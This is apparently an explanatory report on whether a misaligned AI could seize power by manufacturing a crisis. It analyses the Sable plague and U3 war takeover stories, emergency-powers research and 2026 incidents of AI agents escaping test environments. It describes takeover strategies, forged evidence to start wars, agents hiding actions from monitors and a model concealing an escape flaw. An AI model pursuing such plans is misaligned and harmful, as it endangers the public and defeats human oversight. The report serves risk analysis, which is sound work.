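# Whether a misaligned AI could gain power by manufacturing a crisis, and whether it would have better options

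## What does it mean to manufacture a crisis, and when is a strategy dominated?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. In one of the many routes that writers on AI safety have described, the AI secretly causes an emergency, such as a pandemic, a war or a large cyberattack. It then gains power because frightened governments hand it authority, or because the damage leaves nobody strong enough to resist it. The idea appears in published takeover stories, including those about the fictional systems Sable and U3. It is an open question whether an AI could carry out such a plan, and whether an AI capable of it would have an easier way to gain power.

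### Misaligned AI and the pursuit of power

The AI in these accounts is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Definitions vary slightly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) calls a system misaligned when it behaves in unintended ways because of problems with its objectives, while other authors apply the word to the goals themselves. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) compares several definitions and points out how little they require. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. A system willing to start an epidemic to get its way would have to be misaligned in a much stronger sense, either caring very little about harm to people or wanting something else enough to outweigh it.

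Money, computing capacity, legal authority and the ability to prevent one's own shutdown help with almost any goal. A system that makes plans and understands the world well enough to see this therefore has a reason to acquire them, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. Philosophers call goals of this kind instrumentally convergent. Carlsmith ties the argument to two properties, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is accurate enough to represent what gaining or losing power would lead to. He contrasts systems like this with a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't act to frustrate the people cleaning it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same basic claim about the usefulness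 of power, resources and the ability to survive.

Thorstad objects that the claim, even if true, supports less than people think. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a takeover requires showing that AI systems will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the original idea. He models power as the range of results an agent can bring about and proves that, on several ways of comparing such ranges, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer the more powerful position. He expects this to predict behaviour best where near-absolute power is within reach, and to predict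 rather little in a world of many competing powers. Neither philosopher settles whether real systems will seek power. The question here is whether an AI that does want power over people would try to get it by manufacturing a crisis.

### Causing, exploiting and inventing an emergency

A manufactured crisis is a real emergency that an AI deliberately causes to gain from the damage or the response. For example, an AI could secretly bring down a country's payment networks and then offer to run the replacement.

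An AI exploits a crisis when it takes advantage of an emergency that would have happened anyway. For example, a health ministry might put an AI system in charge of hospital supplies during a natural epidemic, and the AI might use the position to make itself hard to remove. An AI might also report an emergency that does not exist, for instance by telling military commanders that missiles are on their way, but this deception lasts only until somebody checks.

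This report covers only manufactured crises, though the boundaries are sometimes unclear. A false report of missiles could start a real war, and an AI could make a natural epidemic worse. A workable test is whether the emergency would have reached that scale without the AI's deliberate act. Requiring a deliberate act excludes scenarios like the one in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), which describes how harms such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power might interact until they amount to a catastrophe. AI would be responsible for that catastrophe in some sense, even if no system had planned it.

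A crisis could bring an AI two gains. People might grant it authority, in the form of access, money or exemption from the usual checks, because it looks like the best available means of ending the emergency. Or the damage might weaken the people and organisations that could otherwise stop it. These gains conflict, because a government has to keep functioning to grant authority and make others respect it, while a crisis meant to weaken opponents works better the more it damages the government. The same damage could also deprive the AI of the electricity, chips and maintenance staff it depends on.

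Neither gain is worth much to the AI unless it leads to lasting control, meaning power that people can't take back after the emergency ends. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

### What else the AI could do

An AI that wants power over people has at least five options:

- It can wait, behaving as its developers wish while its capabilities or its opportunities grow.
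- It can exploit a crisis that has some other cause.
- It can manufacture a crisis.
- It can gain authority through ordinary use, as people hand it more work and more decisions because it handles them well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a deceptive version of this, in which misaligned systems convince people that wide deployment is safe and later use the positions they have gained to disempower them.
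- It can attempt direct seizure, which means taking control by force, intrusion or subversion without first provoking an emergency. The same paper gives the example of an AI that designs new weapons and uses them for extortion or attack.

An AI could seize power directly without defeating the combined armies of the world. In the comments on his post *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected people to lose control before any AI could win such a war, since there are easier ways for them to lose it. An AI might also combine options, such as waiting a year while it gains authority through ordinary use, then seizing the rest. For this comparison, a plan counts as a manufactured crisis only if it would fail, or do much worse, without the emergency.

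### Strict and weak dominance

People who doubt that an AI would manufacture a crisis sometimes call the strategy "dominated". The word comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others do. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) defines two relations between a player's strategies. Strategy A strictly dominates strategy B if A gives a greater payoff than B whatever the other players do. A weakly dominates B if A never gives a smaller payoff than B and gives a greater one in at least one case. Write π(A, s) for the payoff from A when the other players do s. Then:

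- A strictly dominates B if π(A, s) > π(B, s) for every s.
- A weakly dominates B if π(A, s) ≥ π(B, s) for every s, and π(A, s) > π(B, s) for at least one s.

The payoffs below come from an example in the textbook. The rows are one player's strategies and the columns are the other player's possible replies.

| Strategy | Reply E | Reply F | Reply G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
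| D | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A strictly dominates B because it does better in every case (3 rather than 2, 2 rather than 1, and 1 rather than 0). B only weakly dominates D, because it does better against F but ties with D against E and G.

Now let B stand for manufacturing a crisis, A for some simpler route to power, and the columns for three ways governments might respond. The numbers are only illustrative. B is feasible, since the AI can do it and gains something against two of the three responses. But an AI that chooses well will never pick B while A is available. So showing that an AI could manufacture a crisis and profit from it would not establish that the AI had any reason to do so.

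The textbook also advises anyone who claims that a strategy is dominated to name the strategy that dominates it, since "worse" always means worse than something. Saying that a clever AI would surely think of something better is not enough. The alternative must also be available to the same AI in the same situation. If good security rules out A, then B may be the best remaining option, and the table gives no reason to reject it.

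### The looser sense: expected payoff

Changing a single payoff can end dominance in the textbook sense. If the payoff of B against reply E rises from 2 to 4, A no longer dominates B, although A is still better against the other two replies. If manufacturing a crisis were dominated in this strict sense, no response by any government, however frightened or compliant, could make it the AI's better choice.

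Participants in the AI debate therefore often call an option dominated in a weaker sense, meaning that at every level of capability, some alternative has a higher expected payoff. An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, manufacturing a crisis is dominated in this weaker sense if, for every capability level c, there is an alternative x such that EU(x, c) > EU(crisis, c), where EU is the expected payoff, or "expected utility".

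The altered table shows how the two senses differ. Let q be the probability that governments respond with E. B now beats A by 1 in that case and loses to A by 1 in both of the others, so the expected advantage of A over B is (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. If q is one third, A is better on average by one third, but if q is above one half, B is better on average. The comparison now depends on a forecast of what governments will do, whereas the strict claim required no such forecast.

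The sizes of the payoffs also matter here. In the textbook's definition, payoffs record only an order of preference, so someone who prefers Mexican food to Japanese could give them the values 10 and 5, or 100 and −25, and mean the same thing. Changing the values in this way doesn't affect whether one strategy dominates another, but it can change which has the higher average payoff. The looser claim therefore needs some measure of how much better control would be for the AI than its present position, and how much worse it would be for people to catch it and shut it down.

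Under the looser definition, the better alternative can also differ between capability levels. Waiting might beat a manufactured crisis for a weak system, and direct seizure might beat it for a strong one. The claim would be false if manufacturing a crisis were the best option at even one level in between.

The AI's goals are a further complication. Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose. In a version of his example with ten possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that finds nine outcomes excellent (worth 1) and one terrible (worth 0) should rule out the terrible one, for an expected payoff of 1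 rather than 11/12. An agent that cares about only one outcome should raise that outcome's probability, for an expected payoff of 1/4 rather than 1/9.

Whether manufacturing a crisis is dominated in expected payoff may similarly depend on what the AI values, so the answer could differ between two equally capable systems. An AI that is fairly content with its present position would have a strong reason to avoid a plan that risks exposure, because it would have much to lose, while one that sees almost no value in any future it does not control might accept the same risk for a modest chance of success.

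### The redundancy argument

To gain from a manufactured crisis, an AI needs three abilities. It has to predict how institutions will respond, because an emergency that leads governments to disconnect their AI systems would defeat the purpose. It has to prevent attribution, so that no one can establish who or what caused the crisis convincingly enough for others to act. And it has to carry out a long plan through preparation, emergency and aftermath without making a mistake that ruins it. Researchers measure something related to this last ability with an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans.

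The redundancy argument is that an AI can benefit from manufacturing a crisis only if it can predict what institutions will do, avoid being identified and carry out long plans. Any AI with those abilities could gain power more simply by seizing it directly, by gaining authority through ordinary use, or by waiting. If so, manufacturing a crisis is never the best option for an AI that is able to do it.

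Very little published work addresses this argument directly. *AI manufactured crisis don't trust AI to protect us from AI*, a short Effective Altruism Forum post with a score of 4 and no comments, outlines it through a scenario. A rogue AI stirs up panic by spreading disinformation, manipulating data and exploiting existing social divisions. It tailors its messages to people's fears and presents itself as the only solution to the emergency, which may include the threat of rogue AI itself. People then overlook the danger of giving it more autonomy, and it takes the opportunity to escape containment.

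The post offers little evidence. It cites a survey in which a third of Americans believed in a conspiracy that the researchers had made up, but this is weak evidence that a government would hand over emergency powers. Much of what the post describes is also closer to inventing or inflaming an emergency than to causing one. Most importantly, it does not compare the strategy with any alternative, even though an AI that could persuade whole populations in this way might not need a crisis at all.

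Two commenters on paulfchristiano's post came closer to a comparison. One doubted that AI systems with a lot of influence would want a catastrophe, since they would have the most to lose and so a reason to prevent one. The other, who was unsure, replied that a system might at some point gain influence faster or more certainly by causing a catastrophe than by continuing to work within existing rules. It might expect people to coordinate and take back the influence they had lost, or to voluntarily hand over more power to deal with the emergency. Neither commenter estimated how capable a system would have to be before that became true.

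## What do manufactured crises achieve in published takeover scenarios?

Two stories from 2025 describe the strategy in much more detail than those forum posts. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spends three chapters on an AI called Sable, which secretly starts a plague. It is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to ban further AI development. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, follows an AI called U3, which secretly starts a war.

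Both plans succeed only because the authors chose that outcome, so it is more useful to ask what each AI could already do before the crisis, what the crisis added, and why the AI didn't act more directly.

### Sable's plague

A company called Galvanic develops Sable, an AI that becomes more capable the more machines it runs on. Galvanic tests it on mathematics problems, running it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which the video producers AI in Context compare the book with their own retelling, quotes the book's account of this stage. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back because a proof would attract attention. It later breaks into Galvanic's systems and replaces Sable-mini, a smaller version of itself, with one that suits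 its purposes. It also builds a biomedical version that is too limited to do anything except follow orders.

According to Scott Alexander's review of the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, copies of the consumer model then steal Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. They pay for computing with stolen cryptocurrency and set up a large copy of Sable that nobody monitors. Sable then acquires robot factories, laboratories and human helpers, while sabotaging other AI companies. By the time it considers a plague, it has escaped from its developer but still lacks enough computing power to become much more intelligent and a way to survive without people.

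These gaps explain why Sable does not attack at once. If it killed everyone, the power would go off, nobody would maintain the data centres, and it would stop running. It could try to turn itself into a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, but it isn't sure the result would share its goals. It doesn't have enough computing power to solve this alignment problem.

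The plague provides that computing power. The virus causes an apparent mild cold, followed about a month later by an average of twelve different cancers. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it spreads through apparent bad luck, including a distracted security monitor and a researcher who blames the symptoms on stress. Existing drugs are in short supply and treat only eight of the twelve cancers, so people turn to personalised cures that copies of Sable-mini help design. In Alexander's account, they give Sable enormous computing power for this work and use barely monitored AI across the economy to replace lost labour. The virus keeps mutating, and society stays just ahead of it by expanding its use of AI as fast as possible. Eventually Sable solves its alignment problem, becomes superintelligent and no longer needs anyone.

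The mutations matter as much as the first outbreak. A cure would end a single epidemic, and people could then take back the GPUs and restore the usual checks. Because the virus keeps changing, the emergency lasts until Sable is too powerful to stop, so temporary access to resources becomes lasting control. The virus also has to leave enough people healthy to run power stations and make chips.

Sable also has to be the AI that people turn to. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say their best guess is that one AI will pull ahead of the others, and that a story with several would be harder to write. They expect the later stages to go much the same way if a group of AIs carried out the plan together. That is reasonable if the AIs cooperate. But if a competing company's AI could design the cures, it would receive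 the computing power, and Sable would have taken the risk of starting a plague without getting that computing power.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think their argument needs the plague. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they deliberately chose a slow and comprehensible version of events. If Galvanic had told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, the story could have skipped the crisis and gone straight from the opening of Chapter 7 to the contents of Chapter 9. In the story as written, however, the plague is useful to Sable because Galvanic forbids it to improve itself and uses a smaller AI to watch for attempts.

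Alexander has a different reason to doubt that a plague is needed. He expects people to hand the economy over to AI willingly because it makes economic sense. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from about 2005 who thought nobody would be so careless, and that they include the hacking and the bioweapon so that Sable seems to earn its power. This is close to the redundancy argument. If he is right, the plague gets Sable its computing power sooner and with less monitoring, but it also gives people a reason to look for a culprit.

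### U3's war

U3 is far more powerful than Sable when it starts its crisis. It controls the data centres of its developer, OpenEye, and decides what the company's safety experiments appear to show. Copies of it run inside Israeli, Chinese and Russian data centres, and it has hidden computing clusters equivalent to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It does research roughly a thousand times as fast as a human expert. It is also using front companies, whose staff believe they are working on medicine, to develop biological weapons that could destroy modern society.

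In Clymer's scenario, U3 considers waiting for heads of state to bring it into their armed forces and for chief executives to build the economy around it. It rejects this slower route because rival AIs are becoming more capable and more numerous every day, and some of them have noticed that something is wrong. One, called Claudius, accuses U3 of being secretly misaligned, but officials ignore the warning because companies trailing OpenEye have an obvious motive to slow it down. U3 secretly replaces some of its rivals with imitations that share its goals, but others are too well defended to attack.

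The weapon would kill most soldiers, but it would not reach nuclear submarines or pilots in sealed shelters, and the surviving forces could bomb U3's factories before they were properly established. U3 expects to win that fight anyway, but to improve its odds, it first tries to make the strongest countries use up their weapons on each other.

The AI gives American intelligence false evidence that China will invade Taiwan in three months, and gives Chinese leaders false evidence that the United States is planning to strike their AI supply chains. Both lies fit what the two sides can already see. For example, American forces in the Pacific are growing, which makes a planned strike easier for Beijing to believe. A forged order then leads an American warship to fire first. The president is surprised, but he doesn't want to admit a mistake and thinks war was coming anyway, so he persuades Congress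 to authorise it.

Within two weeks, the two countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles and worn down their navies and airbases. U3 doesn't get the full nuclear war it had hoped for, and American officials are suspicious about how the fighting began, but it releases its pathogens anyway. The story's dates conflict, since the war begins in July 2026 and the pandemic follows two weeks later in June. But U3 clearly starts planting evidence months before the pathogens are ready, so the war is part of its plan from an early stage.

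The war achieves less than U3 wanted. As soon as the pandemic begins, the United States and China sign an emergency treaty against their common enemy. They still have nuclear missiles, which they fire at Russian cities after Russia surrenders to U3 in return for vaccines and resistant crops. But they have few conventional missiles left. They fire these at U3's bases, many of which are decoys, and U3 outlasts them.

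A rough calculation shows when starting a war would be worth the risk to U3. Suppose U3's attack would succeed with probability p without a war and p + g after one, and that starting the war has a probability e of exposing U3 in time for people to stop it. The war improves U3's chances only if (1 − e)(p + g) > p, or e < g/(p + g). If p is 0.8 and g is 0.1, the risk of exposure must be below about 11%. The more confident U3 is of winning without a war, the less risk it should accept to start one. In Clymer's story, U3 is already confident and people do become suspicious, so the war is less clearly worth starting than it first appears.

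### What each AI needed from its crisis

Sable's crisis brings it resources and makes people dependent on it, while U3's war prepares the way for an attack. Sable still depends on a working economy, but U3 can let the rest of the economy collapse because it has already built hidden industrial bases on every major continent and found criminal groups and cult leaders who will help staff them.

Neither AI could easily have used the other's plan. A war like U3's would have threatened the computing power Sable was trying to obtain, and in Clymer's story missiles destroy Chinese data centres. A plague like Sable's, which lasts for years, would have given U3's rivals time to catch up.

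The pandemic in Clymer's story is harder to classify than the war. It is mainly a weapon for seizing power directly, but U3 also gains from the response to it when governments surrender in exchange for vaccines. Sable asks people to trust it, whereas U3 has revealed itself by this stage and is openly extorting governments.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a team of forecasters including Alexander, describes a takeover that depends much less on an emergency. In his summary at Astral Codex Ten, the AI gradually becomes misaligned during internal testing, and its developer releases it for the usual commercial reasons. People then give it control of the economy a little at a time because doing so is profitable. The scenario also includes a race between American and Chinese AI developers, but humans start it for their own reasons, so the AI does not have to create the pressure. The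 race resembles a crisis the AI exploits more than one it manufactures, and the AI gains power mainly through the authority people give it in ordinary use.

### Do the stories assume passive defenders?

Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and objects that hardly anyone in the Sable story reacts sensibly. Intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but always blame human hackers. The plague lasts for years and nobody suspects an AI. Hundreds of companies adopt Sable uncritically, and no country has meaningful AI regulation. Kraus considers these assumptions unrealistic even for 2025, and much less plausible in a world where AI has reached Sable's level.

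This objection is strongest against the plague itself. Sable gains from the outbreak only because people respond to it by relying more on AI. If a few investigators had suspected an AI, the same outbreak could have led governments to shut down the systems that Sable depended on. A commenter on Clymer's story similarly predicted that people would suspect AI of causing a pandemic that came from nowhere, and that an enraged public would destroy it.

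Kraus is less fair to the developer. He writes that the team behind Sable does no real safety testing, but in the passages AI in Context quotes, Galvanic uses half a dozen methods to prevent escape, all of which it has validated on earlier models. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they didn't want Sable's success to seem to depend on a cynical portrayal of AI companies. They expect the most reckless real companies to be much worse than Galvanic.

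Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the same complaint about *AI 2027*. In *My response to AI 2027* (vitalik.eth, 2025), he argues that in the scenario the leading AI's capabilities grow rapidly while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they were. He thinks this contradicts the scenario's own forecast that cures for cancer and even ageing will be available by 2029. The Sable story has a similar tension. Its people can design personalised treatments for a dozen cancers, but only through Sable-mini, so the AI that caused the plague also controls their best defence against it.

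In Clymer's story, rival AIs correctly identify the culprit, and some of their data centres are secure enough that U3 leaves them alone. The rivals fail because officials don't believe them. That is easier to accept than nobody suspecting anything, although it still requires officials to ignore a correct warning until it is too late.

In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the objection. They agree that governments could require laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA and could do much more to secure the internet. But they think even an enormous effort would probably fail, because a superintelligence can use any means of doing good in the world to do harm as well. If people blocked one method, it would find another, such as starting a religion or buying robots to build a secret laboratory.

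This reply applies better to the end of the story than to the middle. Sable releases the virus before it is a superintelligence, because it can't safely become one with the computing power it has. At that point it is cleverer than people in many ways but still needs their power stations and GPUs. Better defences could prevent the plague that helps Sable become a superintelligence, even if they might not stop it afterwards.

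### What can a story show?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the more basic objection that the book relies on parables and fiction, including the whole Sable story, instead of a theory that evidence could disprove. If a theory predicts how superintelligent AI will behave but not how the weaker systems before it will, nobody can test it in time. They compare the book's reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is logically possible but implausible without specific evidence.

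They mainly criticise the book's claim that AI systems will develop alien goals, not its account of what Sable does with them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so people have to reason about it before they have direct evidence. Both points have some merit. It is unreasonable to demand an example of an AI starting a plague before taking the possibility seriously. But the Sable story includes claims that researchers can test on weaker systems, such as that an AI could forecast how governments would respond to a shock, or work in secret for months without a serious mistake. If systems kept improving in other ways but remained poor at these tasks, the story would become less believable.

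Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the story as a forecast. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say that every detail in a story about the future is another chance for it to be wrong. They compare predicting the order of technological breakthroughs to predicting the exact weather a month ahead. The plot follows an arbitrary one of Sable's many options, and they believe that nearly all of the others lead to the same outcome. They intend the arguments in the first part of the book to support their case.

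Clymer is even more cautious. He calls his story his worst nightmare, says it isn't a prediction, and admits halfway through that his guesses about what would happen are probably "wildly off". Similarly, the essay *ASI existential risk* uses its own bioweapon scenario to illustrate common arguments and counterarguments, not to persuade anyone that the risk is real.

A story can show that a plan is coherent. The author has to say how each step leads to the next, so readers can look for a step that doesn't work. Another objection under Clymer's story questions such a step. U3's attack leaves only 3% of the world's population alive, and the reader doubted that so few people could keep the necessary industries running. An author can answer such criticism by changing the plot. When AI in Context retold the Sable story, they removed the new technique that lets a single mind think across hundreds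 of thousands of GPUs, which Alexander had criticised as an unjustified assumption. They replaced it with many separate copies of a system more like current language models. Their version suggests that the plot doesn't depend on that breakthrough, though it doesn't make the plot any more likely.

Coherence is a low standard, because a coherent plan can still be improbable. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but can only lower its probability.

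Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that their argument needs only one route to succeed, not this one in particular. If an AI had twenty independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one works. The routes to an AI takeover are not independent, however, because they all require an AI that is misaligned, wants power and avoids being stopped early on. If there is a 30% chance of such an AI existing, the total chance of takeover cannot exceed 30%, however many routes there are.

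The reply also weakens Sable as evidence that an AI would manufacture a crisis, because the more alternatives Sable has, the less reason there is to think that it would choose a plague. To show that it would, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to explain why the other routes were unavailable or worse, which their broader argument doesn't require. Clymer comes closer to explaining this, since his U3 rejects ordinary use as too slow and an attack without a war as too risky. But he also chose how fast U3's rivals would improve and how well the surviving armies would fight. Under different assumptions, U3 might have done better to wait or to attack without a war.

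## How would institutions respond to a crisis, and could an AI predict it?

Sable and U3 both rely on people reacting in one particular way, which a writer can arrange in fiction. Real institutions might respond to an emergency by switching AI systems off, so an AI planning a crisis would need to predict their likely response.

### Emergency powers go to people

Governments often gain power in emergencies. About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, which usually move power from parliaments and courts to the executive and let it restrict civil rights. In the spring of 2020, 99 governments declared a state of emergency over COVID-19.

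Some of that power proves hard to take back. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode, or become less democratic, under a state of emergency. Their *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) had put the figure at 59%. The measure of erosion comes from Varieties of Democracy, a project in which more than 3,000 experts rate countries. Their summary for general readers, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), counts 54 cases in which those experts saw substantial erosion or complete breakdown. When a serious decline coincided with a state of emergency, democracy went on to collapse 86% of the time.

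The 75% is a relative increase. If a democracy would otherwise have a 2% chance of eroding in a given year (an illustrative figure), its chance under an emergency would be 3.5%, and most emergencies would still leave it intact. The association also doesn't prove that emergencies cause the decline. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare an emergency, and Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. The failed coup in Turkey in 2016 gave President Erdoğan an opportunity to take emergency powers, but it doesn't explain why he wanted them. He and his government used those powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs.

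Counting declarations also leaves out governments that rule by decree without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes India doing this through a long series of presidential orders.

Whether a government declares an emergency depends partly on the size of the threat and partly on when the next election is. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) covers 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More terrorist attacks made a declaration more likely, but governments were less likely to make one in an election year, presumably because they expected voters to dislike it. Repression generally rose substantially after a declaration. Countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks, which gives little reason to think the extra powers worked.

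When a constitution makes it easy to declare an emergency, governments declare more of them over natural disasters, but Bjørnskov and Voigt found no such effect for political turmoil. In *Much Ado about Nothing?* (2025), they concluded that terrorist attacks themselves, rather than legislation or constitutional limits, drive how governments respond. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali identified 115 of 853 declarations (about 13%) as unlawful, and found that unlawful declarations were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters. An AI that relied on constitutions would therefore be better at predicting a government's response to a plague that looked natural, like Sable's, than to a war like U3's.

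Emergency powers don't reliably end emergencies either. In a comparison of as many as 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, natural disasters killed more people, for a given number affected, where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. This is a correlation too, but it suggests that governments want these powers for reasons other than disaster relief. An AI could not assume that authority would go to whoever was best at ending the emergency.

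All of this research studies shifts of power to presidents, prime ministers and their cabinets, not to AI systems. An AI would gain power only if the executive then delegated some of its new authority to it. With power concentrated in the executive, the AI would have fewer people to persuade, but the government could also switch AI systems off more quickly. Chatham House, a foreign affairs institute in London, recommends that governments prepare for such shutdowns. It proposes emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, subject to court review, and "kill switches" that developers build into their systems.

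### What followed the AI incidents of 2026

More direct evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents that companies were testing or training broke into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was tiny compared with that of a pandemic or a war, but people knew AI systems were responsible, so the aftermath gives some idea of how institutions respond when they think AI is the cause.

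OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. On 28 September, it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). After a short pause, training restarted on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

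Two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, also examined OpenAI's defences. They found several new weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Governments responded with existing laws. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how the European Union's AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation, even though it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act required a report. California's attorney general sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified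 (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

An OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health statistics. In response, Australia plans to make companies report such incidents and to set up a regulator that can impose large fines, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech television report based on Reuters.

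The United States relied mainly on voluntary measures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. On 16 October, three federal agencies published ten recommended practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies advise developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that they also defined a new kind of incident in which the AI system is the source of the harm, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. State laws are stricter on paper. California's gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are at risk, but Fischer and Presta find that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the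 definition of such an incident.

During the same months, organisations were giving AI more work in computer security. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives network defenders access to models with strong hacking skills. On 11 August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI offered some partners a more powerful model (Moon 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). On 3 September it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). In November it opened a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited group of customers. OpenAI officials said the model had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

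The users include some of the institutions that an AI would have to get past. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a month. The EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access, and Ukraine uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. These details come from OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, in which the company describes its own customers. But the head of NATO's communications agency also praised the models, calling them "a generational leap in cyber security" in a statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*.

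Even OpenAI's effort to contain its AI models gave them a new job. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models look for ways out of its training environment. They escaped from virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. The exercise probably made its systems safer, but a misaligned model doing the same job could report most of the flaws and hide one to use later.

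### Remedy or cause

Companies and governments restricted agents that acted without supervision and attacked outsiders, while organisations found new uses for a model that offered protection from attack. This pattern suggests that an AI gains from an emergency only if people see it as the remedy rather than the cause.

OpenAI's position complicates this, because its agents carried out the attacks and its models were also part of the defence. NATO did not treat the Hugging Face attack as a reason to avoid the company. People seem to have blamed the practice of running agents unsupervised in tests, and not the company's other products. A misaligned AI might therefore survive some blame. If investigators traced a crisis to one model, its developer could withdraw that model and sell another as the solution, much as people in the Sable story turn to Sable-mini for their cures.

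It isn't clear that the attacks caused any of this demand. Daybreak existed before OpenAI expanded it in August, and the company had commercial reasons to find customers. Dempsey notes in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that people had recognised earlier in the year how good AI models were at finding software vulnerabilities, which alone could explain much of the demand.

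Institutions can also use an AI more without giving it more authority. When Poland's cybersecurity team used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in router software, human researchers directed the work and tested the results on real systems. GPT-6 Cyber came with stricter identity checks and more monitoring. An AI that wanted power would value access to NATO's networks, but supervised work like this would give it much less power than Sable got from its plague.

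The benefit may also go to a rival AI, as it could have in the Sable story. The head of NATO's agency said that experience with the models would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions".

None of the 2026 incidents left people desperate. If a plague were killing millions and only one AI could design treatments, governments might tolerate risks they refused to accept over a data breach. They might also be much angrier if they discovered who had caused the plague. The incidents are better evidence of the direction of the response in each case than of its size.

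### The options are easier to predict than the choice

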